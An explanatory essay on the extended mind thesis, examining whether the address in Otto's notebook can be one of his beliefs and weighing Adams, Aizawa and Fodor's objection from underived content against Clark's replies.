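# Underived content and the extended mind: can a written record outside the head be one of a person's beliefs?

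## What is underived content, and what is the case of Otto's notebook?

The extended mind thesis is the claim that items outside a person's body can be part of the physical basis of that person's mental states. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued for it in *The extended mind* (1998) with the example of Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook. In their view, an address in the notebook can be one of Otto's beliefs, just as an address that someone else remembers is one of hers. Critics argue that the notebook doesn't hold beliefs because ink on paper only borrows its meaning from people. Underived content is meaning that something has without borrowing it.

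### Intentionality, content and vehicle

Intentionality is the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the closest thing to a synonym. A belief can be about icebergs, though an iceberg is not about anything, as Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out in *Intentionality*. A film can also be about something, such as Paris. The term has little to do with acting on purpose. Medieval philosophers coined it from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming at something, and in the nineteenth century Franz Brentano revived it and claimed that all and only mental phenomena have this property.

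Aboutness is an odd relation because a belief or desire can be about something that doesn't exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and someone can want a two-ton diamond though there has never been one, but a person can't sit next to a neighbour who doesn't exist. What someone believes also depends on how they think of the object. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, whoever sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone may believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless. Describing a belief fully therefore takes more than identifying the object it is about.

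A belief also has a content. Suppose a woman believes that the Museum of Modern Art in New York is on 53rd Street. Her belief is about the museum, and its content is that the museum is on 53rd Street. She may have another belief about the same museum with a different content, for instance that it opens at ten. Philosophers usually take the content of a belief to be a proposition, which is what two sentences share when they mean the same thing. "Snow is white" and its German translation express one proposition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains.

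The vehicle is the physical item that carries the content. The woman's is presumably some pattern of connections in her brain. A guidebook may carry the same content, with ink on a page as the vehicle. Content and vehicle have different properties, since ink can be blue or smudged, while the content that the museum is on 53rd Street can be true or false. So we can ask where a vehicle is without asking how it got its content.

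### Derived and underived content

Dennett and Haugeland ask what makes the written sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" about Napoleon. The common answer, they report, is that the marks are a sentence in a language whose speakers have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate about him. The shapes alone would not give the sentence this meaning, because with other conventions the same shapes could have meant something else, or nothing.

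A line on a map of California stands for a river because the people who draw and read such maps take it to stand for one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends this account to signposts and paintings. A painting seems to have a subject only to the extent that the painter intends it to have one.

A thought appears to be different. A woman's thought that the museum is on 53rd Street can be about the museum without anyone reading it or agreeing on a convention for it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle draws the contrast using a simpler state, thirst. He compares the statements that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that a certain French sentence means "I am very thirsty". The first reports a real mental state, which is about something because it involves a desire to drink. The French sentence also has a real meaning, but gets it from the people who use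 the language. The lawn has no intentionality, and people speak as if it were thirsty only because it is in a condition in which a person would be. Searle puts remarks about what a thermostat "perceives" in the same class as the remark about the lawn.

Derived content is the content an item has because minds use, intend or interpret it that way. Underived content does not come from any other contentful thing. Derived content is still real content. A map can be literally right or wrong about California, though it has no content independent of its makers and users. On the view that Dennett and Haugeland describe, the underived content of mental states is the source of all other meaning in the world.

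### Underived, intrinsic and observer-relative

The distinction in its present form owes much to Searle and John Haugeland, who used different words for it. Searle has written of "intrinsic" intentionality since 1980, while Haugeland called it "original". Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), treat "original" and "underived" as equivalent. "Intrinsic" is less safe to treat as a synonym. Van Moer complains that the literature never strictly defines intrinsic intentionality and that many philosophers confuse it with original intentionality.

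In its strict sense, an intrinsic property is one that a thing has independently of its relations to other things. Searle himself gives a good example. The moon has its mass intrinsically, but it is a satellite only in relation to the earth. He then says that he does not mean the word in this sense. He stipulates that "intrinsic" intentionality is the real thing, as opposed to the mere appearance of intentionality and to the derived kind. In his usage the word comes close to "underived", and it leaves open whether a thought depends on relations to the world outside the thinker. (Searle believes that it does not, but says that nobody need agree with him on that point to accept his distinctions.)

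His contrasting term elsewhere is "observer-relative", which describes a feature that a thing has only in relation to people who use it or regard it in a certain way. A stone, for example, is a paperweight only because people use it as one. The moon's being a satellite depends on something outside the moon, but it is not observer-relative, because the moon would circle the earth even if there were no people. Van Moer adds that the intentionality of a single phenomenon may be partly intrinsic and partly observer-relative.

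A content can depend on a thing's surroundings and still be underived. Causal theories of content, on which a state has its content because of how it is connected with the world, provide examples. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that an organism represents a fact when one of its parts is in a certain state and has the function of entering that state only if the fact obtains. The *Belief* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the theory with certain marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets line up with the earth's magnetic field, and in the northern hemisphere magnetic north tends downwards. A bacterium that swims towards it therefore reaches deeper water and sediment, away from the oxygen near the surface, which would poison it. On Dretske's theory, the magnets represent the direction of water poor in oxygen.

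No one has to interpret the magnets for them to have this content, and the bacteria don't take it from any other mind or sign, so it is underived by the definition above. But it is not intrinsic in the strict sense, because it depends on the earth's field, on where the oxygen is, and on what such magnets have done for bacteria of this type. A physically identical magnet in a species that had always lived where magnetic north led up to the surface would not have the function of indicating oxygen-poor water, so on this theory it would not represent such water. Showing that some content depends on the environment or on history is therefore not enough to show that it is derived.

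Dretske held that having beliefs requires many such representational systems working together to guide behaviour, some of them acquired through associative learning. These bacteria cannot learn by association, so he did not conclude that they have beliefs.

### Standing belief and functionalism

At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who believes that birds are cute. While she watches a sparrow take a dust bath, she may be consciously thinking that birds are cute, and the belief is then occurrent. An hour later she is thinking of something else but still believes it, so it is now a standing belief, which many authors call dispositional.

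Standing beliefs are also called dispositional beliefs. Corina can be someone who runs a six-minute mile even while she is asleep, provided there are conditions in which she would run one. Similarly, a person with a standing belief would recall it, rely on it in planning or assert it if the occasion arose. On a common picture of memory, a person has a standing belief when a representation with the right content is in storage, and the belief becomes occurrent when she retrieves the representation and uses it in reasoning. This picture does not cover every belief. People who know that there are eight planets also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on, and they can hardly have stored each of these separately. Otto's case concerns the simpler sort of belief, in which a particular item carries the content.

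Functionalism holds that a mental state is a belief, rather than a wish or a pain, because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a simplified example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and it tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays this role in humans and a silicon-based state plays it in Martians, then both are in pain when those states occur. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different physical states can play the same role. Similarly, a hard drive may be plastic or steel and may work by magnetism or by laser, but it counts as a hard drive because of what it does in a computer.

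The role of a belief is harder to set out in full, but functionalists generally mention the following connections:

- Looking at something in good conditions tends to cause the belief that it is as it looks.
- Reflecting on things one already believes tends to cause belief in what plainly follows from them.
- A belief that some action would bring about a result, together with a desire for the result and no stronger contrary desire, tends to cause an intention to act.
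- A belief tends to lead to a sincere assertion when the circumstances favour one.

Functionalists of this kind hold that a state's causal role makes it a belief, but they disagree about whether that role also gives the state its content. Some think it does. Others think the role makes the state a representation, while something else, such as the history of the species or of the individual's learning, helps determine what it represents. Both groups can agree that a belief need not be made of nerve cells.

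### The parity principle

Clark and Chalmers reach Otto in two steps, the first of which is about solving puzzles. A person at a screen has to judge whether a shape will fit into a socket. In one version, she rotates the shape in her mind. In a second, she can either do that or press a button that rotates the image. In a third, set in the future, she has a brain implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer could. Clark and Chalmers consider the implant clearly on a par with ordinary mental rotation. They argue that the button involves the same kind of computation as the implant, spread over a person and a machine. Anyone who counts the implant's work as cognitive but not the button's needs a reason, and the reason can't be that the button's work happens outside the skull, because whether the skull matters is the question in dispute.

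Players of the computer game Tetris do this. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whom Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that a player takes about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape 90 degrees mentally. Rotating it with the button takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often rotate a shape to find out whether it fits, not just to put it in place.

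Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from such cases. If something outside the body does part of a task, and we would readily call that part cognitive if it happened in the head, then it is cognitive outside the head too. By this rule, whether something is cognitive depends on its function, not its location. Philosophers now call the rule the parity principle, though that name does not appear in the 1998 article.

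### Inga and Otto

The rule as it stands covers processing only. Someone could accept it and still hold that beliefs, desires and experiences depend on the brain alone. The second step is about beliefs. (Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may be internal.)

A friend tells Inga about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, and she decides to see it. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, walks there and goes in. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory. It was a standing belief, and recalling it made it occurrent.

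Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns and looks things up when he needs them. He too hears of the exhibition and wants to go. He looks up the museum's address in his notebook, finds that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Clark and Chalmers conclude that, before he looked, Otto too believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, and that the notebook entry was part of this standing belief. They hold that the believer is Otto, not the notebook, and they regard Otto as a system made up of a living body and its outside resources.

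The argument rests on how we explain what people do. We explain Inga's walk by her desire to see the exhibition and her standing belief about the address. We can explain Otto's walk the same way if the notebook entry counts as his belief. Otherwise, we have to say that he wanted to see the exhibition, that he believed the museum was at whatever address was in his notebook, and that the address there was 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers call this "one step too many". We could likewise explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about what is in her memory, but nobody does. Since Otto uses the notebook all the time, the extra step would appear in the explanation of almost everything he does, without adding anything.

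Clark and Chalmers give a functionalist reason for counting the notebook entry as a belief: "What makes some information count as a belief is the role it plays". They argue that we should use the word "belief" in a way that includes Otto's case, because the wider notion is more unified and explains more. They therefore don't dispute an opponent's claim that Otto has no such belief in the standard sense of the word.

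### The conditions on the notebook

Not every useful record is a belief of the person who uses it. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case that make it a clear one:

1. **Constancy.** The notebook is always part of Otto's life. When it contains something relevant to what he is about to do, he seldom acts without looking.
2. **Easy access.** He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
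3. **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds there as soon as he finds it.
4. **Past endorsement.** At some earlier time he consciously accepted the information, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Constancy requires that Otto generally have the information when he needs it. He can still shower without the notebook or be unable to read it in the dark, since Inga also keeps her beliefs while she sleeps. If he consulted a guidebook once, there would be much less reason to credit him with a standing belief. Easy access need not be very fast. Clark and Chalmers imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. She recalls the museum's address more slowly than Inga but still believes that it is on 53rd Street. They would be more reluctant to credit her with the belief if she could recover the address only after a hard struggle or with a psychotherapist's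 help.

Clark and Chalmers are confident that the first three features matter but unsure about the fourth, past conscious endorsement. Perhaps people can acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without ever consciously accepting them. If a stranger secretly adds an entry to Otto's notebook, the fourth condition keeps it out of Otto's beliefs, because the entry is not there as a result of his having accepted it. Without that condition, the entry could count as one of his beliefs at once. Clark and Chalmers do not settle the question of tampering. They also notice that constancy and past endorsement make belief depend partly on the past. One response is to drop the fourth condition and define constancy purely by what Otto is now disposed to do. Another is to let history count, so long as present features matter most.

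The four features come in degrees, and the notion of belief applies less clearly to records that have them to a lesser degree. A personal organiser is much like Otto's notebook if its owner nearly always consults it, but not if she often ignores it. Some of the files on a person's computer may qualify. The internet probably lacks several of the features, unless the user is unusually dependent on it, skilled with it and trusting of it. Intermediate cases may have no definite answer. In a very interdependent couple, one partner's memory might also do for the other what the notebook does for Otto.

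### How the thesis differs from Putnam's and Burge's

By 1998 many philosophers already accepted that the mind depends on the outside world in a different sense. Hilary Putnam in 1975 and Tyler Burge in 1979 had argued that a person's surroundings help determine what her thoughts are about. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. A woman on Earth and her double on Twin Earth may be internally alike, but when each says "water is wet", the first has a belief about water and the second has a belief about XYZ.

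The outside facts that make this difference lie far back in each woman's causal history. If someone carried the woman to Twin Earth overnight, her beliefs in the morning would still be about the water she grew up with, whatever was in the glass in front of her. These facts also make no difference to what the two women do, since their movements are the same. Clark and Chalmers call this passive externalism. They call their own view active externalism because it holds that the outside item helps to drive behaviour here and now.

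Clark and Chalmers use a double of their own, Twin Otto. He is physically just like Otto from the skin inwards, but some time ago he mistakenly wrote in his notebook that the museum was on 51st Street. Otto walks to 53rd Street, while Twin Otto walks to 51st. Clark and Chalmers take this to show that the two men have different beliefs.

Putnam and Burge made a claim about content. They argued that what a belief's vehicle represents depends partly on the world outside the head, which is compatible with every vehicle being inside the head. The extended mind thesis is a claim about vehicles. According to the thesis, one vehicle of Otto's belief about the museum is a line of ink in his notebook. That line is also an English sentence, the standard example of an item with derived content.

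## Why would borrowed meaning stop a record from being a belief?

The line in Otto's notebook and Inga's memory have the same content, that the museum is on 53rd Street, and each helps its owner get there. Critics who appeal to derived content hold that the two differ in how they got that content. This is the kind of objection Clark and Chalmers asked for when they challenged opponents to find an important difference between Otto and Inga other than the fact that her information is inside her head and his isn't.

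### The content condition and its grounds

Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, answered that cognitive states must involve intrinsic, or underived, content. This requirement is one part of their proposed mark of the cognitive, a criterion that separates cognitive processes from all others. The other part concerns how cognitive processes work and draws partly on laws of human memory. Their clear cases of cognitive processes are learning, remembering, perceiving and thinking, which they assume can occur without consciousness.

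Adams and Aizawa believe that people think in a kind of inner language, whose symbols combine as words do in sentences, but the condition doesn't require one. It doesn't even require separate symbols. A system could still meet the condition if the content that roses are red belonged to its whole state and no smaller part carried any content. Evidence against an inner language would therefore not refute the condition.

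They argue mainly from the contrast between written marks and thoughts. Printed words and numerals get their meaning from convention, but no convention makes a brain state part of a woman's thought that the cat is on the mat.

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, later explained why conventions can't currently give brain states their content. To set up a convention, people must be able to pick out the item they are giving a meaning to. A community can agree that a yellow flag will mean surrender because its members can recognise a yellow flag, but nobody can recognise a particular group of neurons in this way. Suppose Jones wants to go to a restaurant in Philadelphia. Her friends know this because she has told them and is looking up the address, but they have no idea which of her brain states carries that content. Adams and Aizawa allow that future technology might give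 people enough access to brain states to settle some of their meanings by agreement.

This explanation rules out only one way for a brain state to borrow its content. If Inga learned the address by reading it, her memory owes its content to an English sentence. The philosopher Justin Fisher raised a problem of this kind in a review of Adams and Aizawa's book on the subject, arguing that the contents of long-term memories derive from the contents of perceptions and short-term memories.

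Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, replied that "derived" has a narrower sense in this debate. He imagines people who agree that a row of strokes on a tape stands for the number of strokes in it. They give a simple computing machine a row of four, and it adds one. In a sense the machine has derived a representation of five from a representation of four, but the new row means five because of the people's agreement, not the machine's work. Aizawa suggests that memories derive from perceptions only as the fifth stroke derives from the first four. Later processes in the brain use representations that already have content, and no part of the brain sets conventions for another. He concedes that one of Fisher's examples needs more work, because perhaps a person can represent one thing as being on another only if she can already represent both.

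Given Aizawa's reply, critics should define "derived" as dependent on people's conventions, intentions or interpretations, because the objection separates Inga's memory from Otto's entry only on that definition. If "derived" meant dependent on any other item with content, Inga's memory might have derived content too.

Adams and Aizawa also appeal to the practice of cognitive science. By 2001 philosophers had spent about twenty years on theories of how mental states get underived content. Dretske explained it by the function of indicating something, Fodor by laws connecting things with mental symbols, and Ruth Millikan by natural selection. They disagree about what underived content is but agree that cognition involves it.

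Psychologists seem to need states with content in their explanations. Adams and Aizawa give the example of the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell." Most English speakers take the first six words as a complete sentence and get stuck at the seventh. The usual explanation is that listeners form a hypothesis about a sentence's structure while they are still hearing it, and then have to revise that hypothesis. A hypothesis has content, so the process involves content.

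Richard Menary, who defends a view related to Clark's, thinks these grounds are weak. In *The holy grail of cognitivism* (2010), he calls the condition a stipulation and doubts that scientists draw the limits of their subject where a few philosophers would. He also points out that nobody has a finished theory of underived content. Adams and Aizawa accept that a derived and an underived item can have the same content. Menary argues that an item contributes to thinking through its content, so how it gets that content shouldn't decide whether it is cognitive.

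Menary is right that the example of the horse and the barn supports only part of the condition. It is evidence that understanding a sentence involves states with content, but not that the content must be underived. The lack of a finished theory damages the claim about Otto more than the claim about Inga. We can know that Inga's memory doesn't get its meaning from convention without knowing what else gives it meaning. But until someone can say what natural conditions give a brain state its content, it is hard to check whether a notebook entry could meet them too.

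### The argument in steps

Adams and Aizawa's application to Otto is short. The symbols in his notebook have merely derived content and Inga's recollection has underived content, so his notes are not beliefs or memories. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Every cognitive state involves underived content.
2. Beliefs are cognitive states.
3. Otto's entry has its content only because of people's conventions and intentions.
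4. Content that an item has only for that reason is derived.
5. So the entry involves no underived content. (From 3 and 4.)
6. So the entry is not a cognitive state. (From 1 and 5.)
7. So the entry is not one of Otto's beliefs. (From 2 and 6.)

None of these steps refers to the skull or the brain. The argument would apply equally to a notebook sewn under Otto's skin, but not to an object outside his body with underived content. It therefore doesn't beg the question in the way Clark and Chalmers warned against.

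Anyone who thinks the entry is a belief has to reject one of the premises. Premise 3 is false if Otto's use of the notebook has given the entry some content that doesn't depend on convention or intention. Premise 1 is false if there are cognitive states but no underived content. It may also be false of the entry alone, if a belief can meet the requirement through other parts of the believer.

The argument also conflicts with the idea that a state's causal role is enough to make it a belief. Adams and Aizawa imagine that cognitive scientists have discovered the program of the human mind and run it on a computer, which multiplies 347 by 957 using the same computational steps as a particular person. Adams and Aizawa maintain that the computer still lacks cognition unless its states meet the conditions for underived content. Functionalists who think content depends on more than causal role could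 accept this. Other functionalists could reply that a state with the full causal role of a belief, including its connections with perception and action, would also have underived content.

### Why the claim is contingent

Adams and Aizawa hold that human cognitive processes do in fact occur in the brain, but could have extended beyond it. They call this view contingent intracranialism. They accept the parity principle, which they take to mean that the skull has no theoretical importance of its own.

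Adams and Aizawa compare cognition with digestion and muscular contraction. Some spiders inject their prey with enzymes that digest it, then suck out the result, so part of their digestion happens outside their bodies. Muscular contraction happens inside the body. When a gardener cuts a branch with shears, the processes in her muscles don't continue into the metal, although she and the shears do the job together. Adams and Aizawa think that cognition could have extended outside the body, as the spiders' digestion does, but that it in fact stays inside, as contraction does.

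In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa describe a case in which the mind would extend. Surgeons might someday replace the light-sensitive cells in a person's retina with synthetic ones that respond to light and handle chemical signals just as the natural cells do. If perception is cognitive and begins at the retina, part of this person's cognition would take place in manufactured devices. Adams and Aizawa think this is quite unlike nearly all present tool use.

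Adams and Aizawa deny that cognition extends in ordinary tool use. In *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, they describe the radical view as the claim that human cognitive processes extend into tools in many everyday cases. They add that the mere possibility of extension follows from many kinds of functionalism and should not excite anyone. Clark doesn't accept that he and Chalmers made the radical claim. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to Adams and Aizawa, he claims that minds like ours can extend into the world without any radically new technology, but he leaves open how often this happens. Otto falls between the two positions, since a notebook is an ordinary tool but few people depend on one as he does.

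Since the claim is contingent, the case against Otto depends on what his notebook entries are like. Adams and Aizawa say that external symbols lack underived content in all known cases, and Aizawa allows that a notebook could in principle have some. But he also writes that a theory which gave underived content to ordinary notebook entries would be close to refuting itself, because such entries are standard examples of derived content. These positions are consistent, but they leave little room for evidence to count in Otto's favour. If a theory implied that Otto's entries had underived content, Aizawa would take this as a reason to doubt the theory.

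### Fodor's mark of the mental

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the objection a broader form in 2009, when he reviewed a book by Clark in the London Review of Books. He first claims that mental states have content and that only mental things do, but revises this because a ringing phone means that someone is calling and Otto's notebook contains his friends' phone numbers. His revised claim is that anything that literally has content is either mental or gets its content from something mental. In his words, underived content is "what minds and only minds have".

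Otto's inscriptions mean something, on this account, because there was something he meant to record when he made them. Their content depends on someone's having thoughts about them. Inga doesn't have to think about her memory for it to have content. She simply has the memory and acts in the light of it. Fodor concludes that representations outside the head depend on representations inside it, and not the other way round. (He adds that treating Inga as if she consulted her memory threatens a regress.)

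This dependence explains why borrowed meaning might matter. If written records get their content from thoughts, then thoughts cannot in general get theirs from written records, and a theory of the mind has to explain the thoughts first. But this alone does not show that the entries in Otto's notebook aren't among his beliefs. Someone could agree that notebooks would mean nothing without meaningful thoughts, and still hold that an entry can become part of a mind once it exists.

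Fodor's criterion would rule out records with borrowed meaning as beliefs by combining two claims: that only minds have underived content, and that underived content is what makes something mental. He needs the second claim for his conclusion about Otto, because it implies that anything mental has underived content. On his view the notebook has none, so if the claim is true of each contentful part of a mind, the notebook is not part of Otto's. The first claim doesn't count against the notebook, and it is open to doubt. On Dretske's theory, the magnets in marine bacteria have underived content, but few people would say these bacteria have minds. Fodor would have to reject the theory or find another way to exclude the magnets.

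Adams and Aizawa claim less. They don't say what makes something mental, and they assume that the mental and the cognitive are different. They think underived content is necessary for cognition but not sufficient, so the bacteria are no problem for them. They also rely more on current science, arguing that cognitive psychologists study a natural kind of process that happens to occur in brains, and that the orthodox view of cognition as confined to the brain reflects what researchers have found. Aizawa even says it wouldn't matter much if these processes had another name. This makes the position easier to defend, but it weakens the conclusion about belief. Clark and Chalmers proposed a wider use of "belief" because they thought it explained more. Even if brains contain a distinctive kind of process, that doesn't by itself show that the wider notion is a bad one.

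Fodor, by contrast, is inclined to think that mental events are internal by nature, which Adams and Aizawa deny. The two versions of the objection also explain derived content differently, since Fodor appeals to what Otto meant and Adams and Aizawa appeal mainly to convention. A complete statement of the objection needs both sources of content. If Otto wrote in a private code, he would still mean something by his marks, though no social convention would cover them. An English sentence that a stranger secretly added to the notebook would have a conventional meaning that Otto never intended.

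Clark answered Fodor in a letter to the London Review of Books. He cited an experiment in which researchers damaged one of a spiny lobster's neurons and replaced it with a silicon circuit, which restored the animal's control of its rhythmic chewing. He then imagined Diva, a woman who loses the ability to do simple division after minor brain damage. An external circuit takes over part of the work, and she can divide as before. Clark thinks her dividing is still a mental process, although part of it takes place in silicon. He argues that it would make no difference if the device communicated with her brain wirelessly or through her senses.

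The wired circuit doesn't answer the objection from derived content, though it is a good reply to the claim that only neurons can take part in thought. The objection has nothing to do with what the parts are made of. The circuit's signals help Diva divide without anyone having to read them. If the device instead showed her numerals on a screen, she would have to understand them, and they would stand for numbers by convention. Switching to a screen, which Clark treats as a change of channel, can therefore bring in derived content.

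### The pencil and the mathematician

Adams and Aizawa think that many arguments for extended minds go wrong before they reach the question of content. They open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about a pencil that thought that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. By "coupled" they mean causally connected, and they charge that Clark and others infer from this connection that the tool is part of the user's cognitive apparatus. They call this inference the coupling-constitution fallacy.

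The inference from being coupled to something to being part of it is invalid in general. A nerve cell that leads to a muscle is coupled to the muscle, and the chemicals it releases make the muscle contract. But the nerve cell is not part of the muscle, and releasing the chemicals is not part of contracting. Similarly, the heart, the blood vessels and their valves all affect how the kidneys filter blood, but the filtering takes place only in the kidneys. Adams and Aizawa think the inference also fails in Otto's case. He always has his notebook with him, uses it a lot and trusts it, but in their view this doesn't make the notebook part of his memory, just as carrying and trusting a rock would not make the rock part of his memory.

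In a more careful version of the inference, a person and a notebook are closely connected, so they form a single cognitive system, and therefore cognition takes place in the notebook as well as the person. Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant that people and their tools form cognitive systems, but they reject the last step because a system can do something that not all of its parts do. A sound system, for example, includes an amplifier and a volume control, but only the speakers produce sound.

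Adams and Aizawa argue that if close connection doesn't settle whether something belongs to a person's cognitive apparatus, the nature of the thing must. They therefore demand a mark of the cognitive. Defining a cognitive process as one coupled to a cognitive agent would not help, because someone would then have to say what makes an agent cognitive. Without a mark, they warn, cognition could spread along causal connections until everything counted as cognitive. Fodor's review gives a small example. Inga asks Otto where the museum is, and he looks it up in his notebook and tells her. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, and if Otto's mind becomes part of Inga's when she relies on his answer, then she loses part of her mind when he loses his notebook.

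Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established mark of the cognitive. They propose one that combines the content condition with the requirement about causal processes. The charge of fallacy therefore depends on the idea of derived content, which they use to explain what the notebook lacks.

Menary denies that defenders of extended minds reason the way the charge describes. They claim that certain processes involving brain, body and surroundings are cognitive, and they try to support this with evidence about how the components work together. They don't start with a finished mind in the head and infer that it spreads into whatever it touches. Menary also complains that Adams and Aizawa never explain how to tell causation from constitution. But his reply leaves defenders with a similar task, since they have to show why an outside component is part of the process and doesn't merely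 affect it.

### Clark's answer

Clark replies to the pencil joke with another. Why did the V4 neuron think that there was a spiral pattern in the stimulus? Because it was coupled to the monkey. V4 is a brain area involved in vision, and no single neuron in it thinks, though each is part of the monkey's visual system. The pencil joke is absurd because it imagines one component thinking by itself, and Clark never claimed that a pencil or a notebook could do that. He finds it hard even to understand the question of whether a single component is "cognitive". In his view, the right kind of coupling makes an object a proper part of a system that thinks.

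He also denies that he and Chalmers counted every connection as the right kind. Their conditions about access and trust were meant to distinguish a resource that a person merely uses from one that has become part of her.

Clark's answer rebuts the pencil joke. The fact that a notebook doesn't think is no evidence that it isn't part of something that thinks, and Adams and Aizawa should agree, given what they say about amplifiers and speakers. The answer also shows that coupling plays some role on any view. Even if only items of a certain nature can be parts of minds, something must determine whose mind a particular item belongs to, and Clark doubts that anything but a past or present causal connection could do so.

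But the answer doesn't establish that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. The nerve cell is still coupled to the muscle without being part of it, so Clark needs his conditions to pick out the couplings that do make something a part. And even if an entry were part of Otto's mind, that wouldn't be enough to make it one of his beliefs. A V4 neuron is part of a monkey's mind, if anything is, but it isn't one of the monkey's beliefs. Clark and Chalmers need their argument about the entry's causal role to show that it is a belief.

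The comparison with the neuron also doesn't refute the content condition. A V4 neuron doesn't think, but its activity, unlike Otto's entry, doesn't represent anything by convention. Clark grants that a thinking system may need some states with underived content, but he denies that this is any reason to require underived content of the notebook itself.

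## Must every part of a believer's mind have underived content?

In his main reply to the objection, in *Memento's Revenge*, Clark grants for the sake of argument that thoughts have underived content and that Otto's entries have only derived content, though he doubts that brain states have a special kind of content. But he sees no reason to think that a person's mental processing must consist solely of items with underived content. If he is right, Otto's thinking as a whole can have underived content even though his notebook has none.

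### What "involve" means

The dispute grew out of an admission in Adams and Aizawa's 2001 article. They argued that cognitive processes must in general involve underived content, but said it was unclear to what extent each state of each process must involve it. They were thinking of a language of thought in which some symbols work like punctuation marks or parentheses. In 2 × (3 + 4), the parentheses don't stand for a number, but they change the result. Similar marks might belong to the language of thought because of how they interact with symbols that have underived content.

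Clark quoted the admission and concluded that the objection from content no longer needed an answer. He reasoned that if a cognitive process can have parts without underived content, Otto's notebook could be one of those parts. His quotation stops just before Adams and Aizawa write that someone might use this point to bring outside items into cognitive processes, and that the answer would depend on the details of each case. A few pages later, they ruled against Otto's notes.

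In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa complained that Clark had first attacked a stricter requirement than theirs and then dismissed their actual one as empty. They require only that a cognitive process involve some underived content, not that every part of it have such content. Suppose a woman thinks that John loves Mary, and the mental sentence that carries this thought ends with a full stop that has no content. Her thought still meets their condition, but a process that involves no underived content fails it and so isn't cognitive. They had already used the condition to argue that turning the shapes in Tetris with a button isn't cognitive. In their view, the shapes are the blocks that the player has to fit together, not representations of them, so nothing on the screen has any content, derived or underived.

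Clark accepted that he had misread the admission, though he said that he still didn't understand the suggestion about punctuation. The word "involve" caused much of the trouble, because the claim that cognition must involve underived content has at least three readings:

- On the every-part reading, each part of a cognitive process must have underived content.
- On the every-sign reading, each part that has any content must have underived content, but other parts need have none.
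- On the whole-process reading, there must be underived content somewhere in the process.

Adams and Aizawa reject the every-part reading, since they allow for mental punctuation. The every-sign reading would suit their purpose, because it allows punctuation and excludes the notebook. But in their correction they state only the whole-process reading, and whether this excludes the notebook depends on where the process begins and ends. A line of ink has no underived content by itself, but when Otto reads the line, understands it and sets off for 53rd Street, the process includes many states that do. Neither side can simply assume its own view of what the process includes, whether that is the ink alone, as critics would have it, or Otto and his notebook together, as Clark and Chalmers would.

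The reason Adams and Aizawa give for admitting punctuation also helps Clark. A mental parenthesis would belong to the inner language because of how it interacts with items that have underived content, and the entry in Otto's notebook interacts with such items whenever he reads it. Anyone who admits the parenthesis, which has no content, must explain why derived content should exclude the entry. The explanation could be that nobody proposes the parenthesis as a belief. It helps to organise a thought whose content other symbols carry, whereas the entry is meant to carry the content itself.

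### The imagined circles

Clark's first example is a person who solves a puzzle about sets by imagining Euler circles. In such a diagram, one circle might stand for poets and another for Greeks, and their overlap for Greek poets. Clark says the overlap's meaning is surely a matter of convention, yet the imagined diagram can be part of a genuinely cognitive process.

Clark used a similar example against Fodor in *Where is my mind?*, a letter to the London Review of Books. Someone imagines doing long division with pen and paper and reads the result off the mental image. Clark took Fodor to believe that a record can't be part of a mind if its owner has to consult and interpret it. The imagined sum is a counterexample because the person constructs it, works on it and consults it inside the head.

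Adams and Aizawa replied that Clark had confused circles on paper with mental images of circles. The drawn circles get their meaning from convention, but it doesn't follow that the mental images do. Adams and Aizawa made the same distinction for words, stop signs and petrol gauges. A stop sign means "stop" by convention, while a mental representation of a stop sign may get its content in whatever natural way a mental representation of a tree does.

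They mention Fodor's theory as one account of how this might happen. Roughly, a mental symbol means *dog* if dogs cause it and other things cause it only because dogs do. A fox at dusk may also cause the symbol, but it wouldn't if dogs didn't. A symbol could have a similar causal connection with stop signs or drawings of circles, even though people invented both.

Clark might answer that nobody would have such an image of overlapping circles if people had never adopted the convention. Adams and Aizawa reply that this would only be a historical dependence. If nobody had invented the car, nobody would have had mental images of cars, but that doesn't make the content of such an image conventional. In the same way, the use of Euler circles may have had to come first without being what gives the image its content. (They add that one could also dispute the historical claim.)

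This works well for what the image depicts, but it is less clear that it works for everything the puzzle-solver uses the image to represent. An image might depict two overlapping circles without any convention, but she must also take the overlap to stand for Greek poets. Adams and Aizawa suggest that natural conditions could supply this meaning too. Yet nothing about a circle connects it with Greeks, and a moment earlier she could have let the same circle stand for dentists.

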